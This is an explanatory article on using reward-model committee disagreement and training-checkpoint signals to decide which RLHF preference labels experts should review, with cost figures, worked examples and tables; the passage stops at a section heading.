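# Using model disagreement to decide which training labels experts should review

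## The labelling problem and the terms it uses

Large language models are trained in stages. A model first learns to predict text, then to imitate good answers that people have written. After that, it usually learns from comparisons, in which a person or another model reads two responses to the same prompt and records which one is better. This last stage is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, although much of the feedback no longer comes from humans. The sets of comparisons range from thousands of items to tens of millions, and some of the recorded judgements are wrong. Experts could correct these errors, but having them read every comparison would be too expensive. Several methods therefore use models, mainly their disagreement or uncertainty about an item, to pick the few items that an expert should review.

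### Preference pairs and reward models

The basic item is the preference pair, which consists of a prompt, two responses and a label marking which response is better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset. The prompt is a question about who the South African president is. An older model, Flan-T5-XXL, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The label marks GPT-4's answer as the better one. An item's recorded label is the label it currently carries, whether a crowd worker or an AI gave it.

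Developers collect comparisons because people find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. But a comparison is an awkward thing to train on directly, so the usual next step is a reward model, a model that learns from preference pairs to give each response a score. Engineers typically build one from an existing language model by removing the layer that predicts the next word and fitting a layer that outputs a single number. No label ever states what that number should be. The link between scores and labels comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

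P(A better than B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) is the score of response A, and sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Predictions depend only on the difference between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes none of them, and a score of 4.2 means nothing on its own.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. Formally, it maximises the average of log sigmoid(r(better) − r(worse)) over all pairs, where the recorded label determines which answer is "better". Differentiating this shows that each pair pulls on the gap between its two scores with a strength equal to one minus the probability that the model currently gives to the recorded label. Suppose the model already puts the Ramaphosa answer ahead by 3. The pull is about 0.05 if the label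 agrees, but about 0.95 in the wrong direction if the annotator clicked the wrong button. A wrong label on an easy item like this one therefore pulls about twenty times as hard as the right label would.

The damage can grow at the next step, when developers train the language model to produce responses that score highly. This training pushes the language model toward whatever the reward model overrates, and Liu and colleagues point out that even a reward model with good average accuracy can fail badly at this step. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the language model on the pairs directly, but the same labelling mistakes still affect the result.

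### Who supplies the labels, and at what price

Labels come from crowd workers, AI judges and experts. AI judges are by far the cheapest. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) had one open model write pairs of responses and another judge them. The judge voted 32 times on each pair, with the order of the responses shuffled, and the majority decided the label. Writing and labelling a pair cost about one cent for general helpfulness and two cents for summaries. They estimate that a crowd-labelled pair costs $1.30, based on a 2022 data collection that cost at least $60,000.

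Expert prices vary so much that a single figure would be misleading. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 practising lawyers assessed AI-written legal work. *JudgmentBench* valued the time of lawyers from large firms at $1,000 an hour and that of lawyers recruited through a data company at $125 an hour, for a total of $48,500 over 242 hours. Much of the work was pro bono, so this total is the estimated value of the lawyers' time, not the amount paid. The median comparison took 1.92 minutes, which comes to $4 to $32 at those rates, or a few hundred to a few thousand times the price of the AI-made pair.

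Medical figures are lower. *ProMedical* (2026), a project on medical language models, paid physicians $4 per pair. Each pair took them around half an hour because they also checked a detailed list of criteria, so they earned about $8 an hour. *ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) paid physicians $24 an hour. Mercor, a company that recruits experts to train AI systems, advertises an average of $86 an hour, according to Fortune (2026). The hourly rate and the time spent on each item both differ more than tenfold between projects, so anyone budgeting for expert review needs to ask about both.

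Paying for expert labels is worthwhile only if they differ enough from cheaper ones, and in medicine they differ a lot. The physicians in *ClinAlign* relabelled 7,034 medical pairs that ordinary users had already labelled, and they matched the users' choice only 60% to 64% of the time. It isn't clear that AI judges close that gap. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, tested three of them on MultiPref, a public dataset in which both crowd workers and screened experts had labelled every item. All three judges agreed more often with the crowd than with the experts, by 4 to 7 percentage points. The judge that Banerjee and colleagues used sided with its own majority in 92% of its votes on helpfulness, but this consistency is not reassuring, because a judge with a fixed bias would do the same.

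### Labelling new items and checking old ones

Experts can spend their time on active learning or relabelling, which people often confuse because the mathematics looks similar. In active learning, experts label selected items that have no label yet, to get a better model from fewer labels. Relabelling has them check selected labels that already exist, to get a cleaner dataset. Sending doubtful preference pairs to experts is relabelling, though many of the scores people use for it come from active learning.

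Active learning and relabelling can give the same pair very different priorities. Suppose a reward model gives response A a 98% chance of being better than response B. Under the Bradley-Terry model, as Liu and colleagues set out, the information in a fresh label grows with p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability, and with how much the two responses differ. At 98%, p(1 − p) is about 0.02, against a maximum of 0.25 for an even split. An active-learning rule would skip this pair because the answer seems almost certain. But if the pair already has a label, and that label is B, then either the model is badly wrong or the label is wrong, so the pair should be among the first to be relabelled.

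Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues (2021) used this extra fact in a score they introduced in *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints*. They worked with photographs and chest X-rays, but the score also applies to labelled pairs. It is the cross-entropy between the recorded label and the model's prediction, minus the entropy of the prediction. The cross-entropy is large when the model gives the recorded label a low probability, and the entropy is large when the model's probabilities are close to even. The pair labelled B scores about 3.8. A pair scores 0, whatever its label, if the model gives both labels equal probability.

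It is less clear how much this matters in practice. In the comparison published with *ActiveLab* (2023), a method for choosing between labelling new items and relabelling old ones, ordinary active-learning methods did poorly at cleaning labels. But when Bernhardt and colleagues replaced their own score with a standard active-learning score, based on disagreement among plausible versions of one model, a classifier's accuracy after cleaning fell only from 68.4% to 68.3%. They relabelled about a third of the data, which may have hidden the difference, because with that much review even a mediocre ranking reaches most of the errors.

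### Mislabelled, ambiguous and unfamiliar items

A pair can look suspicious for quite different reasons, and an expert's time buys something different in each case.

Some pairs are mislabelled, meaning that one response is better but the label marks the other as better. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) treat a preference dataset as a mixture of reliable and unreliable items, and define cleaning as removing or correcting the unreliable ones. An expert can correct a mislabelled pair in a few minutes.

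Other pairs are ambiguous, meaning that competent people would judge them differently. For example, one draft of a letter may be warm and long and the other short and exact, and the choice depends on the reader. Such pairs are common. Jha found that the two experts who labelled the same item in MultiPref disagreed 50.1% of the time, on a scale that allowed ties. In *ClinAlign*, all three physicians agreed on only 55.2% of the pairs. Some of this disagreement is not real ambiguity, because experts also get tired and misread instructions. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls disagreement from such mistakes "noise" and disagreement from people's own beliefs and experience "signal", which it says researchers should keep and study. An expert who reviews an ambiguous pair adds one more opinion, which the next expert may reverse. Bernhardt and colleagues subtract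 the entropy term because ambiguous items use up the budget in their procedure, where annotators keep reviewing an item until one label has a majority.

Other pairs are labelled correctly but are unfamiliar to the model. An expert would readily confirm the label, but the model was trained on too few similar pairs. A reward model trained on everyday chat will be uncertain about two memos on Delaware corporate law, while one trained on legal text may predict the label confidently. An expert's confirmation helps the model but corrects nothing in the dataset. Unfamiliar pairs keep appearing because a language model under training starts to produce responses that were rare or absent in the original preference data.

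Statisticians distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty is the kind that more or better labels would reduce, and it is high for unfamiliar items. Ambiguity (also called aleatoric uncertainty) remains however many labels one collects. A single prediction of 50% doesn't show which kind is present, since the model may lack information about the topic or the public may be evenly split. A committee is a set of models that score the same item, used in the hope that their disagreement will track epistemic uncertainty in particular.

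A mislabelled pair may not produce either sort of doubt. If the models have learned the same mistake that produced the label, they will predict the wrong label with high confidence and little disagreement. This is a confident error, and a rule that selects pairs for review based on doubt will miss it.

### A running example

Suppose a developer has 10,000 preference pairs labelled by an AI judge, that 1,000 of those labels are wrong, and that experts can review 1,000 pairs. These numbers are invented, but at the prices above, labelling the 10,000 pairs would cost one or two hundred dollars and the 1,000 reviews would cost $4,000 to $32,000. Assume for now that experts are always right.

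The developer must decide for each item whether an expert reviews it or the cheap label stands. This decision is called routing. Items that go to an expert are flagged, and the rest are unflagged. If the developer flags 1,000 pairs at random, about 100 of them will have wrong labels, since one label in ten is wrong. Suppose that flagging the 1,000 pairs on which a committee disagrees most catches 450 wrong labels instead.

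| | Wrong label | Right label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, expert reviews | 450 | 550 | 1,000 |
| Unflagged, cheap label stands | 550 | 8,450 | 9,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

For the top row of the table alone, the rule is 4.5 times better than chance. That would be a very good result, since Bernhardt and colleagues report gains of up to four times over random selection in simulations. A paper or product page could honestly report the figure, but the training run will use both rows.

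Error recall is the share of all wrong labels that are flagged, here 450 out of 1,000, or 45%. (The share of flagged items that are wrong is also 45%, but only because this example has as many reviews as errors.) The unflagged error rate is the share of unflagged items whose label is wrong, here 550 out of 9,000, or 6.1%. Flagging items at random would have left it at 10%. After 1,000 expert reviews, the developer will still train on more wrong labels (550) than the experts corrected (450), even though the rule finds far more errors than random choice would.

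Whether these 550 errors are tolerable depends on how they arose. If they are scattered slips, they will partly cancel out when the reward model learns from thousands of other pairs. But if the AI judge made most of them by preferring long answers to correct ones, the reward model will learn to reward length. The selection rule makes the second case more likely, because it has already removed the pairs on which the models disagreed, so many of the remaining errors are ones the models share.

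The developer also cannot see the bottom row. The experts' work reveals the 450, but we know about the 550 only because the example is invented. Published work has the same limit. Yeh and Li compare 13 ways of cleaning preference data by training models on the results and checking whether the models improve, which does not require knowing how many wrong labels each method missed. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) curated a collection of 40 million pairs. In the large automatic stage, they kept every pair whose recorded label their reward model supported with enough confidence, without a further check. Estimating the error rate among such pairs requires a separate check, most simply an expert audit of a random sample. Any routing rule should therefore be judged on whether it finds the errors that matter and how anyone would know what it missed.

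## Disagreement among several reward models

Disagreement among several reward models can identify doubtful pairs before any expert reviews them, so it is the usual starting point for choosing which pairs to send to experts. But most of the evidence for this method comes from active learning rather than relabelling.

### From query by committee to reward models

Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky introduced the method in 1992 and named it query by committee. Many different models can fit the labels collected so far. If they all predict the same label for a new item, learning that label eliminates none of them, but if they split evenly, either answer eliminates half. In 1997, Freund, Seung, Shamir and Tishby proved that for some simple classifiers the method's error falls exponentially with the number of labels requested, whereas with randomly chosen items it falls only in inverse proportion to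 that number. *AERO* (2026), which sends comparisons to a costly labeller when an ensemble disagrees, still cites this analysis. But the proof assumes that every label is correct. One wrong label would eliminate good models and keep bad ones, so the guarantee doesn't carry over to the data discussed here.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) applied the idea to reward models in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They trained software agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots, using people's judgments of which of two video clips, each one or two seconds long, showed better behaviour. They trained each reward model in a committee on its own random sample of these comparisons, drawn with replacement. To choose the next comparisons, they had every reward model predict the winner in each of many candidate pairs, then sent people the pairs on which the predictions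 varied most.

They called this a "crude approximation" and reported that it made results worse on some tasks. They wrote that it would be ideal to choose questions by the expected value of the answer. A small test in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) was also inconclusive. Six people each labelled 100 comparisons in a maze task, and the researchers trained on 15 at a time. Choosing the 15 by disagreement did slightly worse than choosing at random when the pool was one person's labels, and slightly better when it was all 600. The researchers suggest that selection matters more when the pool is larger. Despite these mixed results, *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) describes ensemble disagreement as the most common uncertainty-based way to choose comparisons.

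### Building a committee

A committee of reward models is useful only if its members disagree where the data don't settle the answer. Methods that produce more varied members also take more compute.

The most direct method is to train several complete reward models from different random seeds, often on different random samples of the data. Using four models requires four training runs and four passes over every pair. *Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials* (2026), a review of the same technique in materials science, gives three to eight models as typical. Reward models may need more deliberate variety because they usually start from the same pretrained language model. A new seed changes the order of the training data and the starting weights of the scoring layer, but everything else starts the same.

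It takes much less computation to run each response through one language model, the backbone, store the list of numbers it computes for the text, and train several small networks, or heads, to turn those numbers into a score. The backbone stays frozen. Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, used heads with a few million parameters each, which let them work with backbones of up to 140 billion parameters on a single GPU. The drawback is that every head receives the same numbers, so if the backbone represents a correct drug dose and a wrong one almost identically, all the heads will score the two responses about equally. Heads can also converge on the same solution during training. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, counter this with a penalty that pulls each head toward its own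 random starting weights and weakens as labels accumulate.

Engineers can give each reward model in an ensemble its own LoRA adapter, a small set of trainable changes to the weights of a shared model. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) reports that adapters with different random starts did not give satisfactory uncertainty estimates, probably because they were too alike. The paper therefore adds a term to the training objective to make the adapters differ more.

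A single trained reward model can supply a whole committee. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) uses the curvature of the training loss to estimate which other values of the final scoring layer's roughly 512 weights would fit the data almost as well. Drawing weights from that range gives any number of committee members with no further training, but they differ only in the last layer.

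Building members on different base models should add more variety, since the developers of those models used different training data. Each member then needs its own training run, and the scores may be on different scales, so comparing predicted probabilities is safer than comparing raw scores. A panel of different AI judges needs no training. At the prices Banerjee and colleagues paid, five judges would cost at most about $1,000 for the 10,000 pairs in the running example. Repeated votes from one judge can't replace the panel, because they measure only that judge's consistency. Using different judges doesn't guarantee variety either, since the three that Jha tested all agreed more with crowd workers than with experts.

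*RewardUQ* (2026) compared several kinds of committee, along with single-model alternatives, on accuracy and calibration (how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right). Model size and starting point mattered most. Most earlier work started from general-purpose language models, and the comparison suggests that much of it would have done better starting from a model already tuned to score responses. On a fixed budget, improving the starting model will probably help more than adding committee members.

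### Three measures of disagreement

Suppose K reward models score responses A and B. For model k, the score difference is d_k = r_k(A) − r_k(B), and the sigmoid function converts it into p_k, the model's estimated probability that A is better.

Vote entropy uses only each member's choice of winner. If a share q of the members picks A, then

vote entropy = −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q)

With natural logarithms, the result is measured in nats and has a maximum of ln 2, or about 0.69, when the committee splits evenly. The variance of the votes, q(1 − q), ranks pairs in the same order.

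The variance of the reward difference also takes account of the size of each lead:

variance = [(d_1 − d̄)² + … + (d_K − d̄)²] / (K − 1)

where d̄ is the mean lead. The subtraction of one response's score from the other's has to come first. Suppose one member scores A and B at 6 and 4, and another scores them at 1 and −1. Their scores for A differ by 5, but both put A ahead by 2, so they don't disagree about the pair at all. *RewardUQ* and Melikidze and colleagues measure the spread of each response's score separately. Both therefore add a training penalty that keeps scores centred on zero, so that such offsets don't look like uncertainty.

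Mutual information uses the probabilities:

mutual information = H(p̄) − [H(p_1) + … + H(p_K)] / K

Here p̄ is the mean of the members' probabilities, and H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) is the entropy of a single probability. The first term is the uncertainty of the committee as a whole, and the second is the average uncertainty of its individual members. The difference between the two terms comes from disagreement among members, so it estimates epistemic uncertainty. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) named this approach Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD) because it selects items on which plausible versions of a model disagree most about the outcome.

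Suppose four members assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 to A. The mean is 0.5, which has an entropy of 0.693 nats. Each member's own entropy is 0.325, so the mutual information is 0.693 − 0.325, or about 0.37. If all four members assign 0.5, the mean is the same, but each member's entropy is also 0.693, so the mutual information is zero. It is also zero if all four assign 0.95.

| Probabilities that A is better | Mean | Vote entropy | Variance of reward difference | Mutual information |
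|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 6.4 | 0.37 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | undefined (ties) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.51, 0.51, 0.49, 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.002 | 0.0002 |
| 0.953, 0.953, 0.9997, 0.9997 | 0.98 | 0 | 8.3 | 0.02 |

The three measures can produce very different results. Vote entropy treats predictions of 51% and 49% as complete disagreement. The variance is highest in the bottom row, where two members put A ahead by 3 and two put it ahead by 8, although all four are nearly certain that A is better. That spread matters for getting accurate scores but not for checking whether the label is right. Mutual information is low in both cases, which makes it the best of the three for labels that only record which response is better.

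The four members at 0.95 could all be wrong, and no formula that uses only their predictions can detect such a confident error.

*Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) points out that mutual information measures how much a label would reveal about a model's parameters, and that a label informative in this sense may not improve the predictions people need. A pair on an obscure topic can score highly even if its label would barely affect the model's behaviour elsewhere.

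### Why the top scores pick near-copies

BALD was designed to pick one item, retrain the model and then pick again. Retraining after every label is too slow for large models, so developers usually take a whole batch of top-scoring items. As *BatchBALD* (2019) explains, this amounts to adding up the items' separate scores, which can count the same information many times. Suppose 50 pairs all depend on the same point of Delaware corporate law, and the same two committee members give A a probability of 0.9 on every pair while the other two give it 0.1. The separate scores add up to about 18 nats. But together the labels can reveal only which half of the committee is right, which is worth at most ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. The first few labels would nearly settle that, and the rest would add almost nothing.

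Melo and colleagues found this problem in real preference data. Their pool had about 93,000 comparisons in which people had chosen between two summaries of a Reddit post, but only about 14,000 distinct prompts, so many comparisons shared a prompt. When they picked batches by mutual information alone, only about 70% of the prompts in a batch were distinct, and the resulting models were no better than those trained on random pairs.

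The BAL-PM method adds a second term to each pair's mutual information. This term is larger for prompts whose representations in the backbone are far from those of prompts already chosen. The algorithm updates it after every pick, which is quick because it doesn't require retraining. With this term, nearly all the prompts in each batch were distinct for most of the experiment. BAL-PM matched random selection with 33% fewer labels on Reddit posts and 68% fewer on news articles, a kind of text absent from its training data. The saving on Reddit posts was about the same with backbones of 70 and 140 billion parameters.

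The gain was smaller than these percentages suggest. On Reddit posts, the models' average loss moved only between about 0.63 and 0.61 nats, while a model that always answered 50% would score 0.69. Labellers agree with one another on only about 60% to 75% of such comparisons, which limits how far the loss can fall. Because the loss improved so slowly as labels were added, even a small difference in loss corresponded to thousands of labels. Melo and colleagues also warn that the second term may favour nonsensical prompts, which can lie far from everything else.

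### Do the most disputed pairs teach the most?

Selecting by disagreement makes sense for training only if disputed pairs improve a model more than other pairs do. Melikidze and colleagues tested several selection rules. Thirty language models from 12 families, with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters, wrote responses to each of about 60,000 prompts. A committee of heads scored the responses, a selection rule picked two per prompt, and an AI judge decided which was better. The researchers retrained the committee after each batch. They then used each rule's pairs to train a new reward model and, separately, to fine-tune a language model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains directly on the pairs.

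| Rule | Pair it picks for each prompt | Gain, fine-tuned model | Gain, reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two responses | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| InfoMax | The pair whose winner is most uncertain to the committee | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| DRTS | A plausible best response and a plausible worst one | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | The pair with the largest plausible gap in quality | 0.120 | 0.339 |
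| DeltaQwen | A large model's response and a small model's | 0.137 | 0.100 |

The starting scores were 0.506 and 0.290, and the researchers ignore differences below 0.008 for fine-tuned models and 0.02 for reward models. InfoMax, the rule based most purely on disagreement, was worse than random choice for fine-tuning and no better for reward models. The researchers' own rules, DRTS and DeltaUCB, did much better at fine-tuning, and 5,000 to 10,000 of their pairs beat 60,000 random ones. About half of DRTS's fine-tuning gain comes from AlpacaEval 2, one of the four benchmarks. Without it, the mean gain is still 0.083, compared with 0.036 for random pairs.

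Both of these rules look for a large predicted gap in quality. Melikidze and colleagues argue that a large gap gives a clear training signal, while comparing two similar answers gives a noisy one. But a large gap is not enough. DeltaQwen, which always compares the same two models, was the best rule for fine-tuning but far worse than random choice for reward models. The researchers attribute the poor result to a lack of variety. An AI judge supplied the labels in this experiment, so the results could differ with human experts, who may be more reliable on close comparisons.

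Statistical theory helps explain why disputed pairs can be less useful than expected. The information in a label depends on p(1 − p) and on the difference between the responses, and one often falls as the other rises. In the simplest case, the reward depends on one feature, so the gap in reward is proportional to the difference in that feature, and the information is proportional to gap² × p(1 − p). The information is zero for a tie and peaks at a gap of about 2.4, where the better response wins 92% of the time. At a gap of 6, it is about four fifths below the peak.

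With many features, two responses can have close overall scores and still differ a lot in individual features, so the calculation has to cover the whole batch. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) uses D-optimal design, a technique from classical statistics, to pick the batch that most reduces the volume of the range of plausible weights in the reward model's last layer. The paper compares eight selection rules using three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, with existing reward models in place of human labellers. D-optimal design beat choosing the closest pairs, choosing the pairs with the largest gaps, and BatchBALD, and its results varied less between runs.

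Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue for selecting close pairs, but only those whose winner is still in doubt. They rank pairs by w − |m|, where m is the estimated gap between the two responses and w is the uncertainty around it. DeltaUCB in effect ranks pairs by w + |m|. The two papers compute w differently, but both favour high uncertainty. They differ on the gap, with Zhao and Jun favouring small gaps and DeltaUCB favouring large ones. For example, suppose one pair has a gap of 5 and an uncertainty of 2, and another has a gap of 0.5 and an uncertainty of 1. Zhao and Jun's rule picks the second pair because the first already has a clear winner, whereas DeltaUCB picks the first.

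The difference makes sense given their goals. Zhao and Jun want a reward model that picks the right winner for every pair in a fixed pool, so more labels for a settled pair are wasted. In their example, one feature has a small effect, ε, and all the others have clear effects. A rule that always labels the most uncertain pair needs a number of labels proportional to d/ε², where d is the number of features, while their method needs a number proportional to d + 1/ε². With 100 features and ε = 0.1, the first rule needs 10,000 labels and theirs needs 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

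The practical gains are smaller. On a public dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers, reward models trained on pairs chosen by their rule predicted held-out labels more accurately than models trained using five alternatives, including D-optimal design and choosing the closest pairs. But when they used the reward models to pick the best of eight responses, the advantage over some alternatives was too small to be certain. Choosing the closest pairs without regard to uncertainty did badly on their synthetic data because most of the labels went to one group of similar pairs.

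Large gaps don't always help either. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule that first picks the prompts on which a model's responses are most unpredictable and then picks the pairs with the largest predicted gap. The model under training wrote both responses in each pair. With models of up to 7 billion parameters, the rule had no consistent advantage over random choice, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. It did prevent some training runs of one small model from collapsing. The study used no committee, so it is evidence about gaps, not disagreement. Large-gap rules may work better when the candidate responses come from models of very different quality, as in *ActiveUltraFeedback*.

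### Choosing labels to check

These experiments measured how good a model became for a given number of labels, not how many wrong labels a rule found. Disputed pairs could be poor training material and still be a good place to look for errors. A close pair may teach a model little partly because its label is so often wrong, which would be a reason to check it. The best direct evidence comes from materials science, where researchers can compute the correct answer and compare it with the committee's. *Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials* reports that several recent comparisons found only a weak and unreliable correlation between disagreement and error. Predicting the energy of a group of atoms is very different from judging two answers, but the result is a reason not to assume that disagreement finds wrong labels.

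Like other active-learning scores, disagreement scores don't depend on the recorded label. If four reward models put the probability that response A is better at 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 for one pair, and all put it at 0.95 for another, mutual information ranks the first pair far higher. It does so even if the second pair's recorded label is B, which is almost certainly wrong by the models' estimates.

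Mutual information can still help decide which doubtful labels an expert should review. The label-cleaning score that Bernhardt and colleagues use is zero both when the members predict 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 and when they all predict 0.5, because the mean is 0.5 in both cases. Mutual information is higher in the first case. Members that confidently contradict each other have learned different things from the data, so there may be a correct answer that an expert can identify. When every member predicts 0.5, the pair is more likely to be ambiguous.

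Variety within a batch is also less desirable when checking a dataset than when choosing pairs to train on. If 50 similar pairs have wrong labels, a developer choosing training pairs can label a few and skip the rest, but one checking a dataset needs to fix all 50, and a rule like BAL-PM's would steer the experts away from most of them. It would be better to check a few and, if they are wrong, send the whole group for review.

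Finally, when the labels already exist, the committee has usually been trained on the same labels it is used to check. If all the members have memorised a wrong label, they will all predict it. Training each member on a random sample drawn with replacement, as Christiano and colleagues did, partly solves this, because each sample leaves out about 37% of the pairs. The developer can then judge each pair using only the members that did not train on it. With four members, about 16% of pairs appear in every sample, so 1,600 of the 10,000 pairs in the running example cannot be judged this way. With eight members, the figure falls to about 250, though measuring disagreement takes at least two members that did not train on the pair. The developer can avoid this gap by splitting the data into fixed parts and leaving each part out of the training data for several members.

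## Changes across training checkpoints and conflicts with the recorded label

Developers can also find doubtful labels from a single training run, without a committee. They routinely save checkpoints, which are copies of the model from different moments in its training. At each checkpoint, they can check the probability the model assigns to a pair's recorded label. Unlike committee disagreement, these probabilities depend on the recorded label, so developers can use them to find labels that conflict with what the model has learned from the other pairs. Researchers developed the main methods between 2018 and 2021 for images and short texts, and others have since applied related methods to preference data.

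### Four pairs over five checkpoints

Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, described each training item by the mean and spread of the probability given to its recorded label:

mean = (p_1 + … + p_E) / E

spread = √{[(p_1 − mean)² + … + (p_E − mean)²] / E}

Here p_1 to p_E are the probabilities after each of the E epochs, or passes through the training data. The paper calls the two numbers "confidence" and "variability".

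Another signal is the forgetting event, which occurs when a model that predicted an item's label correctly gets it wrong the next time (Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues, 2018, *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*). Items that the model never gets right have no forgetting events, so the researchers manually put them at the top of the ranking.

*Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking* (Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) averaged margins instead of probabilities. The margin is the model's raw score for the recorded label minus its highest score for any other label. For a preference pair, this is the reward margin, which equals ln(p/(1 − p)) under the Bradley-Terry model.

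The table applies these measures to four invented pairs, counting a probability of exactly 0.5 as a wrong prediction.

| Pair | Probability of recorded label at five checkpoints | Mean | Spread | Average margin | Forgetting events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.55, 0.70, 0.85, 0.93, 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Contested | 0.50, 0.30, 0.70, 0.40, 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.0 | 1 |
| Probably mislabelled | 0.30, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10, 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.08 | −1.7 | 0 (never right) |
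| Mislabelled but memorised | 0.20, 0.30, 0.60, 0.90, 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.9 | 0 |

At the final checkpoint, the model gives the memorised error's recorded label a probability of 0.98, so the error looks even safer than the easy pair. Averaging over the run helps only a little, because the memorised error still has a higher mean than the contested pair. An expert who started from the lowest mean would reach it third. Counting forgetting events misses it entirely, because once the model started predicting the recorded label, it never stopped.

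Spread is a poor guide to contested pairs, although the value of 0.31 stands out. The probability of any label the model learns steadily will rise over the run, and here the easy pair has a larger spread than the contested one. The early checkpoints are more useful. Over the first two, the mislabelled pairs each average 0.25, compared with 0.40 for the contested pair and about 0.63 for the easy one.

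Pleiss and colleagues explain this pattern as a conflict between two influences. Training on the mislabelled item pushes the model towards the wrong label, while training on similar, correctly labelled items pushes it towards the right one. The similar items usually have more influence at first. Later the model can learn the wrong label for that item without changing its predictions elsewhere. Reward models also fit wrong labels. In *PaTaRM* (2025), a standard Bradley-Terry reward model fitted randomly flipped labels, and its best performance fell steadily as the share of flipped labels rose.

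The checkpoints share one starting point and one set of labels, and each later checkpoint develops out of the earlier ones. Swayamdipta and colleagues note that a committee of checkpoints takes less compute than separately trained models but is less diverse. Agreement among five checkpoints is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among five independent models.

### Planted errors and real ones

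Swayamdipta and colleagues tested their measures by flipping 1% of the training labels in WinoGrande, a set of fill-in-the-blank puzzles that require common sense, and retraining the model. A simple classifier that used only the mean then separated the flipped labels from the rest perfectly. One that used only the spread had an F1 score of 70%. F1 combines the share of errors found with the share of flagged labels that are wrong.

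The same classifier did much worse on WinoGrande's original labels, flagging only 31 of about 40,000 items. Two of the researchers then relabelled a sample of flagged and unflagged items without seeing the recorded labels. They judged 67% of the flagged items to be mislabelled or ambiguous, but also 13% of the unflagged ones. At those rates, there would be about 20 problem items among the flagged and about 5,000 among the unflagged, so the classifier found less than 1% of them. On SNLI, a larger dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the classifier flagged 15,000 of 500,000 items. The researchers judged 76% of the flagged items and 4% of the unflagged ones to be mislabelled or ambiguous, which implies that the classifier found a little over a third of the problem items.

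These are rough estimates, because the researchers sampled only 50 items from each group and counted ambiguous items along with errors. Still, the gap between planted and real errors is large enough to matter. The planted errors were unusually easy to find because the researchers had flipped labels that the model learned easily, where a wrong label conflicts most with everything else. Real annotators probably make more of their mistakes on confusing items.

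### Stopping before the model memorises

Pleiss and colleagues stop training before the first planned drop in the learning rate, roughly halfway through a normal run, when the model has not yet memorised many labels. To set the average margin below which an item counts as mislabelled, they move some training items into an invented extra class. Every label in that class is wrong by construction, so its items provide examples of the margins that wrong labels produce. They flag any other item whose average margin is below the 99th percentile of the average margins for these deliberate errors. They then do a second run with different items in the extra class, to check the items used as deliberate errors in the first. The two runs together take about as much computation as one ordinary training run.

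When many images were mislabelled at random, the method found at least 90% of the wrong labels, and at least 90% of the items it flagged were mislabelled. It found far fewer of the wrong labels when 30% or 40% of all labels were wrong in a consistent way, such as birds always labelled as dogs.

Preference pairs have no natural extra class, because one response or the other must win. A developer could flip some labels instead, but if one label in ten is already wrong, as in the running example, one random flip in ten would correct an error. Flipping only easy pairs, as Swayamdipta and colleagues did, would mostly avoid this. But the flipped pairs would then have lower margins than typical real errors, so the threshold would be too strict and miss many real errors.

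Preference training also tends to be short and often goes through the data only once. With a single pass, it is impossible to count forgetting events from one epoch to the next. A small advantage is that the model's prediction for a pair just before it trains on that pair has not been influenced by the pair's own label. Toneva and colleagues record predictions at this point, which requires no extra pass through the data. But in a single-epoch run, the predictions for the earliest pairs come from a model that has learned almost nothing.

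### Ten reward models from one recipe

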